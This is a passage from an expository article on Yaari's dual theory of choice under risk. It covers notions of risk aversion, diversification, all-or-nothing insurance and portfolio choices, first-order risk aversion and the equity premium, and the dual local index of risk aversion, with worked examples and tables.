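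Yaari and Ailsa Röell each proved this result for the dual theory. In 1987, Chew Soo Hong, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved a more general result for the theory that transforms both money and probabilities, where strong risk aversion requires both a concave U and a convex f. The dual theory's result also has a converse: if X and Y have the same mean and everyone with a linear U and a convex f prefers X to Y, then Y is a mean-preserving spread of X. Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004) prove this again by a short construction in *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk*. Strongly risk-averse people in the dual theory thus agree on exactly the same comparisons as expected-utility maximisers with a concave U.

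### Preferring the mean for sure

Weak risk aversion needs only f(p) ≤ p for every p. If that holds, then for a gamble with non-negative payoffs

V(X) = ∫ f(P(X > t)) dt ≤ ∫ P(X > t) dt,

and the right-hand side is the mean. Adding a constant to every payoff extends this to gambles with losses. Conversely, if f(p) > p for some p, a gamble that pays 1 with probability p is worth more than its mean to her. Every convex f with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 lies on or below the diagonal, but plenty of functions below the diagonal are not convex.

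Suppose f joins the points (0, 0), (0.5, 0.4), (0.75, 0.45) and (1, 1) by straight lines. It never rises above the diagonal, so a person with this f prefers 1 for sure to any gamble with a mean of 1. The slope of f is 0.8 up to 0.5, then 0.2 up to 0.75, then 2.2. A gamble that pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ has a value to her of f(0.75) + f(0.25) = 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. A coin flip for 0 or 2 has the same mean and is more spread out, but she values it more, at 2 × f(0.5) = 0.8.

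We can turn the three-outcome gamble into the coin flip by splitting the probability of ½ on the payoff 1 into two quarters and moving one down to 0 and the other up to 2. The quarter that moves down has a weight of only 0.05, because it lies on the flat stretch of f. The quarter that moves up has a weight of 0.20, so she gains 0.15 from the spread.

Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, defends such preferences, arguing that it is too demanding to require a risk-averse person to dislike every mean-preserving spread. She quotes an example by Michael Landsberger and Isaac Meilijson. One gamble wins or loses 1,000 with a probability of 49.8% each, wins or loses 2 million with a probability of 0.1% each, and otherwise pays nothing. The other wins or loses 2 million with a probability of 0.2% each and otherwise pays nothing. The second is a mean-preserving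 spread of the first, but it almost certainly pays nothing, while the first almost certainly wins or loses 1,000. Cohen thinks that many weakly risk-averse people would choose the second. She offers no data, and anyone whom a loss of 2 million would ruin has a good reason to choose the first, since the second doubles the chance of that loss.

### Spreads that offer no hedge

John Quiggin responded to such examples by narrowing the class of spreads that a risk-averse person must dislike. Y is a monotone spread of X if it has the same distribution as X + Z, where Z has mean zero and is comonotonic with X. Z then pays most where X pays most, so it never hedges X. Monotone risk aversion is a dislike of all such spreads. In general it lies between weak and strong risk aversion, and it implies the weak kind because any gamble is a monotone spread of its own mean.

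In the dual theory, monotone risk aversion coincides with weak risk aversion. Monotone risk aversion is aversion to adding to X a zero-mean risk Z that is comonotonic with X. Because X and Z are comonotonic, V(X + Z) = V(X) + V(Z). If f(p) ≤ p for all p, then V(Z) is at most the mean of Z, which is zero, so V(X + Z) ≤ V(X).

Three gambles, each with four equally likely payoffs, show the difference. Cohen takes the numbers from Alain Chateauneuf, who used them as the incomes of four people. The last column gives each gamble's value to the person with the kinked f above, who weights the payoffs, from worst to best, by 0.55, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.20.

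| Gamble | Worst | Second | Third | Best | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 905 |
| B | 800 | 950 | 950 | 1,100 | 897.5 |
| C | 850 | 925 | 975 | 1,050 | 918.75 |

A is a mean-preserving spread of both B and C. Going from C to A changes the payoffs, ordered from worst to best, by −50, −25, +25 and +50. These changes increase from each payoff to the next, so the spread is monotone and she dislikes it. Going from B to A changes the payoffs by 0, −50, +50 and 0, which is not a monotone spread, and she likes it.

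### Spreads at the ends

Some conditions on f are stronger than f(p) ≤ p but weaker than convexity, and two of them have a simple meaning in insurance and lotteries. If a loss occurs with probability s, a dual-theory person will pay up to h(s)/s times the expected loss to insure it. The function f is star-shaped at 1 if this ratio never falls as the loss becomes rarer. Chateauneuf and colleagues point out that every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser will also pay relatively more to insure a rarer loss. The person with the kinked f does so too, since she would pay up to 1.2 times the expected loss if its probability is one half and up to 2.2 times if it is a quarter or less.

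Similarly, f is star-shaped at 0 if f(p)/p never falls as p rises. If her chance of winning falls, the prize must then rise at least in proportion to compensate her. The kinked f fails this test because she values a 50% chance of a prize at 80% of the expected winnings, but a 75% chance at only 60%.

Côté, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Risk-insurance parity*, connect these shapes to two new kinds of risk aversion. A right-handle spread takes money only from the worst payoff, and a left-handle spread adds money only to the best one. The names come from picturing a distribution with a handle at each end, with the worst outcome on the right because losses count as positive. In the dual theory, a person dislikes all right-handle spreads exactly when f is star-shaped at 1, and all left-handle spreads exactly when f is star-shaped at 0.

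The person with the kinked f therefore dislikes right-handle spreads but likes some others. A gamble that pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ is worth 0.65 to her. She dislikes lowering the worst payoff to −1 and raising the middle one to 1½, which cuts the value to 0.225. She likes raising the best payoff to 3 and lowering the middle one to ½, which lifts the value to 0.725.

Côté and colleagues arrived at these notions from insurance contracts. They ask whether a person prefers a contract that pays according to her own loss to a payment with the same distribution that depends on something else, such as an index that tracks her loss badly. Always preferring her own contract is equivalent to a different kind of risk aversion for each type of contract:

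- full cover at every premium: weak risk aversion;
- a single contract that covers a fixed share of any loss: strong risk aversion;
- contracts with a deductible, where the insurer pays only the part of a loss above some threshold: right-handle risk aversion;
- contracts with a cap on the payout: left-handle risk aversion.

These equivalences hold for any continuous preferences, not only in the dual theory. In the dual theory, the two handle notions coincide with the left-monotone and right-monotone notions that Chateauneuf and colleagues characterised by star-shaped functions in 2004. Left and right are swapped because Chateauneuf and colleagues counted gains as positive.

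A function can be star-shaped at both ends without being convex. One example connects (0, 0), (¼, 0), (½, ¼), (¾, ⅜) and (1, 1) with straight lines. Its weights on four equally likely payoffs, from worst to best, are 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 0. A person with this f dislikes every spread that takes money only from the worst payoff or adds it only to the best, but she would still choose A over B in the table because she values A at 862.5 and B at 856.25.

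### Who diversifies

Eddie Dekel proposed in 1989 to define a taste for diversification as follows: if a person is indifferent between X and Y, she likes any mixture of the two payments at least as much as either. He showed that this is in general a stricter requirement than strong risk aversion, as *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (2026) recounts. In the dual theory a convex f is enough. Let X\* and Y\* have the same distributions as X and Y, but pay off in the same order, so that they are comonotonic. The sum X\* + Y\* is at least as risky as X + Y and has the same mean, so for a strongly risk-averse person

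V(X + Y) ≥ V(X\* + Y\*) = V(X) + V(Y).

The same holds for mixtures, so the mixture of two equally good gambles is at least as good as either.

When a person is less than strongly risk-averse, whether she wants to diversify depends on how the two gambles move together. Côté and colleagues show that a weakly risk-averse person in the dual theory will mix two equally good gambles if the mixture removes all risk. If f is star-shaped at both ends, she will mix them whenever one always falls as the other rises, even if some risk remains.

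The kinked f satisfies only the weak condition and the condition at 1. Suppose two bets each pay 0 or 2 on a fair coin, so that either bet alone is worth 0.8 to an agent with this f. If exactly one of the bets always pays 2, half of each gives 1 for sure, which she prefers to either bet alone. If the bets use separate coins, half of each gives 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. This is worth only 0.65, so she puts everything on one bet.

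A decision maker in Yaari's dual theory can refuse to diversify between two bets even when they never pay out together. For example, if one bet pays 2 with probability ¼ and the other pays 1 with probability ½, she may value each bet at 0.4 but a combination of half of each at 0.325.

### All or nothing

Even a strongly risk-averse person in the dual theory does not spread her money between a safe and a risky asset. Suppose each dollar in the safe asset returns r and each dollar in the risky one returns R, and she puts a share a of her money in the risky one. A sure amount is comonotonic with everything, so the value per dollar is

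V(aR + (1 − a)r) = a V(R) + (1 − a) r.

In the dual theory, the value of a portfolio is linear in a, the share invested in the risky asset. If V(R), the value of the risky return, is above the riskless return r, the investor puts everything in the risky asset, and if it is below r, she invests nothing in it. She is indifferent between all shares only if the two are equal. Yaari pointed out this plunging behaviour in his original article.

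An investor with f(p) = p² divides her money between a safe asset that returns 1 and a risky asset that returns 0.5 or 2.4 with equal probability. For the risky asset, V(R) is 0.5 + ¼ × 1.9 = 0.975, below the safe return of 1, so she holds none of it, although its mean return is 1.45. If the good return rises to 2.6, V(R) becomes 1.025 and she puts in all her money. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would raise the share in the risky asset from about 64% to about 69%.

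The line is straight because there is only one source of risk. Hadar and Seo (1995), in *Asset diversification in Yaari's dual theory*, showed that with two or more risky assets, conditions under which expected-utility maximisers diversify are also sufficient for people in the dual theory to diversify. For example, someone with f(p) = p² values two independent coin bets together at more than twice one bet alone, so she prefers half of each to the whole of either.

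Insurance works in the same way. If she can insure a share a of a loss L for a times a premium P, the total cost of the risk and the insurance to her is

(1 − a) × ∫ h(P(L > t)) dt + a P,

which is again linear in a. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of losing 1,000, she therefore buys full cover at any premium below 19.90 and none at any premium above it. An expected-utility maximiser with a smooth concave U would cover only part of the loss at any premium above the expected loss of 10, if she bought cover at all.

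Doherty and Eeckhoudt (1995), in *Optimal Insurance without Expected Utility*, reworked the standard models of insurance in the dual theory and found this all-or-nothing result for one insurable risk and a linear contract. They also found that she may choose partial cover if the contract has a deductible or if she faces a background risk, such as a risky asset that she cannot insure or the possibility that the insurer goes bankrupt. The predictions are then closer to those of expected utility, though not identical.

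We can find her best deductible by dividing the loss into one-dollar layers. If S is the probability that the loss reaches a given layer, keeping that layer costs her h(S), and insuring it costs 1.3 × S when the insurer charges 1.3 times the expected payout. With h(p) = 2p − p², the ratio h(S)/S is 2 − S, so she insures the layers with S below 0.7. If the loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, those are the layers above 300, and her best deductible is 300. The risk and the insurance together then cost her 609.5, compared with 650 with full cover and about 667 with none.

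In the same calculation, star-shapedness at 1 makes h(S)/S rise as the layers become rarer, so she keeps the common small losses and insures the rare large ones. According to Chateauneuf and colleagues, aversion to left-monotone spreads is the weakest kind of risk aversion under which deductible contracts are optimal.

Whether plunging counts for or against the theory depends partly on how often people do it. *Statistical Tests of the Demand for Insurance* (Corcos, Pannequin and Montmarquette, 2017) reports an experiment in which 117 people in Montreal each received 1,000 units of experimental money and faced a 10% risk of losing all of it. Over six rounds with different insurance prices, they chose among 21 levels of cover. They chose full cover in 36% of decisions and none in 21%. Random choice would have produced these two options less than 10% of the time.

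Expected utility also predicts all-or-nothing cover at most of these prices, so the rounds that distinguish the two theories are those in which cover cost more than the expected loss it insured. In those rounds, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser should buy partial cover or none, but the risk-averse participants tended to buy full cover, which favours the dual theory. However, 43% of all decisions were for partial cover, which the dual theory allows only if people are exactly indifferent. People may also have chosen full or no cover because these were the two most obvious options on the list, rather than because of how they weight probabilities.

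Outside the laboratory, a portfolio with a single asset gives little evidence about the investor's attitude to risk. In *Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility*, Chambers and Gerasimou (2023) note that such portfolios are common and prove that any finite set of them that fits risk-averse expected utility also fits many other preferences, including risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones.

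The dual theory predicts that someone with one risky asset will move all their savings when its return rises slightly past some threshold, which few investors would do. The theory does better at explaining why some people hold no risky assets at all, despite the higher average return. An expected-utility maximiser with a smooth U should always hold at least a little, by Arrow's argument about small stakes.

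### Small bets

Arrow's argument fails in the dual theory. There V(tε) = t V(ε) for any zero-mean risk ε and stake t > 0, so the premium is proportional to the stake, not to its square. Segal and Spivak (1990), in *First order versus second order risk aversion*, introduced names for the two cases. Risk aversion is first-order if the premium for a small risk tε is proportional to t, and second-order if it is proportional to t².

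Suppose f(½) = ¼, as with f(p) = p². A coin flip that wins or loses t is then worth −t + ¼ × 2t = −t/2, so the risk premium is t/2. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth of 100 would pay about t²/200 to avoid the same bet. The Gini mean difference is the expected absolute difference between two independent draws. It equals t for this bet, because two draws differ by 2t half the time.

| Stake t | Premium, logarithmic utility | Premium, dual theory | Dual premium ÷ variance | Dual premium ÷ Gini mean difference |
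|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 |

For logarithmic utility, the premium divided by the variance is about 0.005 in every row, which is half the Arrow–Pratt index. In the dual theory this ratio is 1/(2t), which grows without limit as the stake t shrinks. Multiplying the variance by a fixed measure of risk aversion therefore cannot give the premium for small bets. The dual-theory premium divided by the Gini mean difference stays at ½.

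The reason is a kink in her preferences at certainty. With f(½) = ¼, she values a coin flip at ¾ of the smaller payoff plus ¼ of the larger. Starting from a sure amount, adding a dollar to heads makes heads the larger payoff and raises the value by 25 cents, while taking a dollar off heads makes it the smaller payoff and lowers the value by 75 cents. For someone with a smooth U, a tiny gain and a tiny loss on heads count equally. Segal and Spivak (1996) proved in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* that, in general, first-order risk aversion is equivalent to a kink of this sort in the local utility functions that Mark Machina uses to approximate preferences near a given gamble.

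Expected utility can also produce such a kink if U has one. But Epstein and Zin (1990) point out in *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle* that an increasing concave U can have kinks at only countably many wealth levels, whereas the dual theory has one at every sure amount.

A drawback of first-order risk aversion is that it persists however small the stakes. A person with f(½) = ¼ turns down any coin flip on which she would win less than three times what she could lose, so she would refuse to risk one cent to win two and a half.

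Epstein and Zin applied the same property to a puzzle in finance. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned nearly 7% a year on average after inflation, while safe debt returned 0.8%. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had shown in 1985 that a standard model with plausible risk aversion could produce a gap of at most 0.35 percentage points. Consumption in the United States grew too smoothly for people to demand a much larger premium, with average growth of 1.8% a year and a standard deviation of 3.6%. Because the variance of growth is only about 0.0013, a premium proportional to the variance is tiny, and one proportional to the standard deviation is much larger.

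Epstein and Zin gave the typical investor dual preferences with h(p) = √p, so that the worse half of outcomes gets a weight of about 0.71. Because the value is linear in the fraction of wealth invested in stocks, an investor who willingly holds all her wealth in stocks and could also hold debt must value the two equally. The safe return is then the certainty equivalent of the stock return, and the gap between the average returns is her risk premium for stocks. With growth equally likely to be one standard deviation above or below its average, the safe return was 2.6% and the gap was 1.6 percentage points. With a rarer but deeper bad state, the gap was 2.1 points. Epstein and Zin concluded that first-order risk aversion could explain a gap of about 2 points, compared with 6.2 in the data, and so resolve only part of the puzzle.

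The improvement over second-order risk aversion is smaller than the comparison with Mehra and Prescott suggests. Epstein and Zin also solved a version with the same attitude to saving but an ordinary power utility for risk. With a relative risk aversion of 10, the upper end of what economists considered plausible, they found a gap of 1.3 percentage points between stock and safe returns, and a safe return of 3.8%. The dual version did better mainly on the safe return.

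Epstein and Zin also calculated what investors with different preferences and wealth of 75,000 would pay to avoid a coin flip. For a stake of 250, the dual investor would pay 103.55, and a power-utility investor with a relative risk aversion of 10 would pay 4.17. For a stake of 25,000, the dual investor would pay 10,355 and the power-utility investor 21,009. Epstein and Zin thought the dual investor's premium was too high for the smallest bets and too low for the largest. They attributed the low premium to the dual theory's linearity in money, and showed that a slightly curved utility function raises it while leaving the premiums for small bets almost unchanged.

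## The dual local index of absolute risk aversion

In the dual theory U is a straight line, so the Arrow–Pratt index −U″/U′ is zero for everyone, including people who would pay a great deal to avoid risk. Yaari (1986), in *Univariate and multivariate comparisons of risk aversion*, called such indices "either undefined or else irrelevant" outside expected utility. He replaced the utility function in the ratio with the weighting function, which gives the dual local index

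−h″(p)/h′(p).

In terms of f, the same number is f″(q)/f′(q) at q = 1 − p.

Yaari's chapter appeared in a volume in honour of Kenneth Arrow, a year before the article on the dual theory. He used the ratio to compare entire weighting functions and did not connect it with what a person would pay to avoid a particular risk. Eeckhoudt and Laeven, who describe the chapter as little used, made that connection thirty years later.

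Unlike the Arrow–Pratt index, which is local to a level of wealth, the dual index is local to a position in the ranking of outcomes. At p = 0.1 it concerns outcomes near the tenth percentile of a person's gamble, whatever they are worth. The person puts weight h′(p) on outcomes at position p, and the index is the proportional rate at which that weight falls as p rises. For example, if h(p) = 2p − p², the weight falls by 2%, from 1 to 0.98, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.51, so the index at the median is 2.

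Unlike the Arrow–Pratt index, the dual index has no monetary unit. An Arrow–Pratt index of 0.01 per dollar becomes 0.0001 when money is measured in cents. The dual index also determines h completely, because h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, whereas the Arrow–Pratt index determines utility only up to an arbitrary zero and unit.

### Deriving the index

Eeckhoudt and Laeven start from a gamble A that pays −1 with probability p₀ and +1 otherwise, on top of the person's wealth. They take a probability ε away from each outcome and give the combined probability 2ε to a middle outcome x. This produces a second gamble B:

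- −1 with probability p₀ − ε;
- x with probability 2ε;
- +1 with probability 1 − p₀ − ε.

If x is 0, the two gambles have the same mean and A is a mean-preserving spread of B, so a strongly risk-averse person prefers B. As x falls, B becomes less attractive until she is indifferent. At that point, ρ = −x is her risk premium for the spread, which she gives up only if the middle outcome occurs.

In the dual theory A is worth 1 − 2h(p₀), apart from her wealth, which adds the same amount to both gambles and cancels. In B the middle outcome occupies the positions from p₀ − ε to p₀ + ε. Its weight is therefore h(p₀ + ε) − h(p₀ − ε), and B is worth

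1 − h(p₀ − ε) − h(p₀ + ε) − ρ × [h(p₀ + ε) − h(p₀ − ε)].

Setting the two values equal gives the exact premium:

ρ = {[h(p₀) − h(p₀ − ε)] − [h(p₀ + ε) − h(p₀)]} / [h(p₀ + ε) − h(p₀ − ε)].

The numerator is the weight on the lower half of the middle band minus the weight on its upper half, and the denominator is the weight on the whole band. To second order,

h(p₀ ± ε) ≈ h(p₀) ± ε h′(p₀) + ½ε² h″(p₀).

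The numerator is then −ε² h″(p₀) and the denominator is 2ε h′(p₀), so

ρ ≈ (ε/2) × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)).

For h(p) = 2p − p², p₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the weights on the lower and upper halves of the band are 0.0525 and 0.0475, so the exact premium is 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. The index is 2, so the approximation is 0.025 × 2 = 0.05, which is exact because h is quadratic. With h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³, the exact premium is 0.0997 and the approximation is 0.1. Widening the band to ε = 0.25 changes these to 0.46 and 0.5.

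A small risk in the dual derivation is one that a person is unlikely to face. The stakes stay at ±1 while the probability 2ε of facing the risk shrinks towards zero. In the Arrow–Pratt derivation, the person is certain to face the risk, and its stakes shrink towards zero. The dual stakes can be any size because the premium is proportional to them. A house fire can therefore be a small risk in the dual sense, although the loss is too large for the Arrow–Pratt formula however rare the fire is. The formula for risks with more than two outcomes has the same index, multiplied by a measure of dispersion that the next section introduces.

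The division by h′ needs a different justification from the division by U′, since h has no arbitrary unit to remove and h″ already means something alone. The numerator −ε² h″(p₀) is the value the person loses by holding A instead of B with x = 0, measured in sure money. Dividing by the weight on the middle outcome converts that sum into money she gives up only when the middle outcome occurs. For h(p) = 2p − p² and ε = 0.05 the figures are:

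| Position p₀ | Loss in sure money | Weight on the middle outcome | Premium ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The spread is equally bad for her wherever it lies, but her premium is nine times as high near the top as near the bottom, because dollars in her best outcomes carry so little weight that she is willing to give up many of them to avoid the spread.

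### Three families of weighting functions

The function h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, which corresponds to f(q) = q^k, values a gamble at the expected worst of k independent draws when k is a whole number. Its index is (k − 1)/(1 − p). When k = 1, the person values gambles at their mean and the index is zero. When k > 1, the index rises without limit as p approaches 1, because the weight on the very best outcomes falls to zero. With q = 1 − p, the index is (k − 1)/q, which has the same form as the Arrow–Pratt index of logarithmic or square-root utility, a constant divided by wealth.

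The dual counterpart of the utility function −e^(−γx) is

h(p) = (1 − e^(−cp))/(1 − e^(−c)),

whose index equals c at every position. The exact premium for the two-point spread is then the hyperbolic tangent of cε/2, wherever the spread lies. Someone with c = 2 gives the worst outcome e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the best.

Prelec's function, with α between 0 and 1, becomes h(p) = 1 − exp(−(−ln(1 − p))^α) in terms of cumulative probabilities. Writing L for −ln(1 − p), its index is

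(1 − α + αL^α − L)/((1 − p)L).

For every α, the index is zero at L = 1, or p = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. It is positive below that position and negative above it. A person with this function dislikes spreads among her worse outcomes and likes them among her best, the pattern that many experiments find. With α = 0.65 and ε = 0.05, her premium is about 0.109 at p₀ = 0.1 and −0.098 at p₀ = 0.9. There, she would accept the middle outcome in place of the spread only if it were at least 0.098 above zero.

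| Weighting function | Index at p = 0.1 | Index at p = 0.5 | Index at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 |
| k = 3 | 2.22 | 4 | 20 |
| Constant index, c = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 4.17 | 0.49 | −3.63 |

The index requires a smooth h, and all three families are smooth. Guriev's firm puts one weight on the worst quarter of outcomes and a lower weight on the rest, so its index is zero at every position except p = 0.25, where it does not exist. The firm is still risk-averse, though someone who looked only at the index would think it values projects at their mean. For a spread centred on p₀ = 0.25, the exact formula gives a premium of 0.056 for every ε up to 0.25, so the premium does not shrink with the probability as it does for a smooth h.

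### The probability premium

Instead of asking how much money a person would give up to avoid the spread from B to A, one can ask how much better the odds in A would have to be before she accepted it. Her probability premium μ is the probability that has to move from −1 to +1 in gamble A to make it as good as B with x = 0. In the dual theory it solves

h(p₀ − μ) = ½ h(p₀ − ε) + ½ h(p₀ + ε),

and the same Taylor expansion gives μ ≈ ½ε² × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)). With h(p) = 2p − p², p₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the exact value is 0.00249 and the approximation 0.0025. Lowering the chance of losing from 50% to 49.75% is enough.

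*Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* interprets the probability premium in terms of incomes. Going from A to B shrinks the shares of rich and poor people and enlarges the middle class. The probability premium is then the share of the population that would have to go from poor to rich to make A as good as B.

The equation for μ has exactly the form of the equation for the risk premium under expected utility, U(w − π) = ½U(w − e) + ½U(w + e), with probabilities in the place of wealth. The other two premia match as well. Under expected utility, the probability premium γ for a bet of ±e is

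γ = ½ × {[U(w) − U(w − e)] − [U(w + e) − U(w)]} / [U(w + e) − U(w − e)],

and replacing U with h, w with p₀ and e with ε gives the dual risk premium for stakes of ±½. Eeckhoudt and Laeven chose stakes of ±½ in their 2015 article, where the two outcomes differ by exactly 1, just as the probabilities in a coin flip add up to 1. With that choice the approximations are:

| | Expected utility, stake ±e on a coin flip | Dual theory, ±½ with probability ε each |
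|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | ½ e² × (−U″/U′) | ¼ ε × (−h″/h′) |
| Probability premium | ¼ e × (−U″/U′) | ½ ε² × (−h″/h′) |

In the dual theory, the probability premium therefore shrinks in proportion to ε² and the risk premium in proportion to ε. Under expected utility the pattern is reversed for the stake e, with the risk premium shrinking in proportion to e² and the probability premium in proportion to e.

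For small ε, the two premia for the same spread are worth about the same on average. Moving a probability μ from −1 to +1 raises the mean of A by 2μ, and lowering the middle outcome of B by ρ lowers its mean by 2ερ. In the example, these amounts are 0.00499 and 0.005.

*Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* shows why the difference in order matters when people pool risks. Suppose someone with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 can agree to split losses equally with another person who might also lose 1,000, though never at the same time. In the dual theory with h(p) = 2p − p², bearing her own risk is as bad for her as a sure loss of 19.90. If the other person's chance of a loss is also 1%, pooling gives her a 2% chance of losing 500, which is as bad as a sure loss of 19.80, so she joins. She refuses if the other person's chance exceeds about 1.01%. If her own chance is 0.1%, she refuses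 when the other person's exceeds 0.1001%.

A person with logarithmic utility and wealth of 2,000 is far more willing to share. Losing 1,000 lowers her utility by 0.693, and losing 500 lowers it by 0.288. If her own chance of a loss is 1%, she will share with anyone whose chance is below about 1.41%, and this 41% margin stays the same however small her own chance is. An aversion to spreads that is proportional to ε can thus outweigh a partner's higher chance of a loss, but one proportional to ε² cannot when losses are rare. At a kink in h, the aversion is again proportional to ε.

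### Comparing two people

Pratt's theorem extends the Arrow–Pratt index from small risks to all risks, and the dual index has a theorem of the same kind. Eeckhoudt and Laeven consider two people in the dual theory with smooth weighting functions h₁ and h₂ whose slopes are positive. They prove that five conditions are equivalent:

1. The second person's index is at least as high as the first's at every position p.
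2. Her risk premium ρ is at least as high for every p₀ and every possible ε, large or small.
3. Her probability premium μ is at least as high for every p₀ and every possible ε.
4. h₂ is a concave transformation of h₁, that is, h₂ = T(h₁) for some increasing concave function T.
5. For any two bands of positions, one above the other, the weight on the upper band divided by the weight on the lower band is at most as high for her as for the first person.

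Yaari had already shown in 1986 that conditions 1 and 4 are equivalent, and the calculation for utility functions also works with h in place of U. Condition 5 restates the concavity of T, because a function is concave when its average slope over a higher interval never exceeds its average slope over a lower one.

Condition 5 leads to condition 2. Let R be the weight on the upper half of the middle band divided by the weight on the lower half. The exact premium is then (1 − R)/(1 + R), which rises as R falls, so the person with the lower R has the higher premium. Condition 3 follows from condition 4 by Jensen's inequality. Applying T to the first person's equation for μ₁ gives

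h₂(p₀ − μ₁) ≥ ½ h₂(p₀ − ε) + ½ h₂(p₀ + ε) = h₂(p₀ − μ₂),

and therefore μ₂ ≥ μ₁. Conditions 2 and 3 each imply condition 1 by the approximations for narrow spreads. Eeckhoudt and Laeven point out that the proof is essentially Pratt's own argument with the two premia exchanged.

A person with k = 3 is more risk-averse than one with k = 2 by all five conditions. Her index is 2/(1 − p), compared with 1/(1 − p) for k = 2. Her weighting function is 1 − (1 − h₂)^1.5, where h₂ is the weighting function for k = 2. She gives the best quarter of outcomes 1/37 as much weight as the worst quarter, while a person with k = 2 gives it 1/7 as much.

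The premia in the theorem concern symmetric spreads with two outcomes, but the ranking applies to many other spreads. In *Risk Aversion over Finite Domains*, Baccelli, Schollmeyer and Jansen (2021) call one gamble a spread of another if its bad outcomes are worse and its good outcomes better, meaning that their distribution functions cross once, though their means may differ. They call one person strongly more risk-averse than another if the second accepts every such spread that the first accepts. In the dual theory, this holds exactly when condition 4 holds.

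Many pairs of people cannot be ranked in this way. The person with the constant index of 2 has a higher index than the person with k = 2 below the median and a lower one above it, because the latter's index, 1/(1 − p), rises past 2 at p = ½. For a spread with ε = 0.05 around p₀ = 0.1, the person with the constant index would give up 0.050 and the other 0.028. Around p₀ = 0.9, they would give up 0.050 and 0.25. Which of them pays more for insurance also depends on the chance of loss. For full cover against a 25% chance of losing 100, the person with the constant index pays up to 45.5 and the other up to 43.8. At a 75% chance, they pay up to 89.8 and 93.8.

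### A single number for risk aversion

van Beesten (2024), in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*, proposes a number between 0 and 1 that ranks all strongly risk-averse people in the dual theory, including pairs whose indices cross. The starting point is expected shortfall. Someone who values a gamble at the average of its worst 5% has the degree 0.95, and in general the degree is α if she looks only at the worst share 1 − α. Valuing gambles at their mean has degree 0, and valuing them at their worst outcome has degree 1.

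Every convex f is a mixture of expected shortfalls, so the remaining step is to combine their degrees. There is no single natural way to do this, and van Beesten uses a parameter, written m here. For a mixture, (1 − degree)^m is the average of its components' values of (1 − degree)^m, with logarithms in place of powers when m = 0. Together with a continuity condition, this determines the degree for each m. A lower m gives more influence to the components that concentrate on the very worst outcomes.

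For m = 1 the degree is 1 − 2∫f(q) dq, which is twice the area between f and the diagonal. Economists who measure income inequality call this the Gini coefficient of the curve. For m = −1 the degree is 1 − 1/h′(0), so it depends only on h′(0), the weight of the worst outcome. If h′ is positive everywhere, h′(0) equals h′(1) times the exponential of the average of the dual index over all positions.

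| Weighting function | Degree, m = 1 | Degree, m = 0 | Degree, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.333 | 0.393 | 0.500 |
| Constant index, c = 2 | 0.313 | 0.409 | 0.568 |

So the ranking depends on m. Van Beesten gives the choice of m a practical meaning. For every m above −1, the degree is a function of what a person would pay to be rid of a loss whose distribution depends on m. The distribution is uniform for m = 1, exponential for m = 0 and heavier-tailed for negative m. The person with k = 2 would pay up to 667 for cover against a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and the person with the constant index would pay up to 657. For an exponentially distributed loss with a mean of 1,000, they would pay up to 1,500 and 1,526 respectively. This suggests choosing m to match the tail of the losses in question.

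If one person's index is at least as high as another's at every position, her degree is at least as high for every m. The converse fails, which is the drawback of a complete ranking. A higher degree guarantees a higher premium only for losses of the matching distribution, whereas a higher index guarantees one for every spread in the theorem. The degree also doesn't cover people whose f is not convex, such as those with Prelec's function. Van Beesten proves that the degrees for all whole numbers m ≥ 1 together determine f exactly, but comparing people by all of them again leaves some pairs unranked.

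### Spreads inside a gamble and moves away from certainty

The Arrow–Pratt premium is what a person pays to eliminate a risk. The premium that defines the dual index is what a person pays to exchange one gamble for a slightly less risky one, and neither A nor B is a sure amount. One can therefore object that the dual index measures something other than risk aversion in the ordinary sense.

Eeckhoudt and Laeven reply that their definition contains the Arrow–Pratt comparison as the special case p₀ = ε = ½, where B pays the middle outcome for certain and A is a fair coin flip for ±1. For smaller ε, the outcomes that A and B share have the same positions in both, so they carry the same weights and cancel. The person then compares a fixed outcome with a risk around it, as in Arrow and Pratt, but faces that choice only with probability 2ε.

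The reply shows that the two premia belong to one definition, but the index still does not measure locally what certainty is worth. At p₀ = ε = ½ the band covers every position from 0 to 1, and the premium is 2h(½) − 1, which depends on the total weight on the worse half of outcomes. The person with k = 2 and the person with a constant index of 2 have the same index at the median, but they would pay 0.5 and 0.46 respectively to avoid the coin flip. Smaller stakes do not remove this discrepancy, because these two premia shrink in proportion to the stakes.

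If one person's index is at least as high as another's at every position, T is concave with T(0) = 0 and T(1) = 1, so her h is at least as high everywhere and she pays at least as much to replace any gamble with a sure amount. The converse is false. Curello and colleagues recall Yaari's 1969 definition, which compares gambles only with sure amounts: one person is more risk-averse than another if, whenever she accepts a gamble over a sure amount, the other person does too. Under expected utility, this definition is equivalent to a higher Arrow–Pratt index at every wealth level. In the dual theory, with payoffs that can be any amount in an interval, Baccelli and colleagues note that the definition requires only that her f is nowhere above the other person's.

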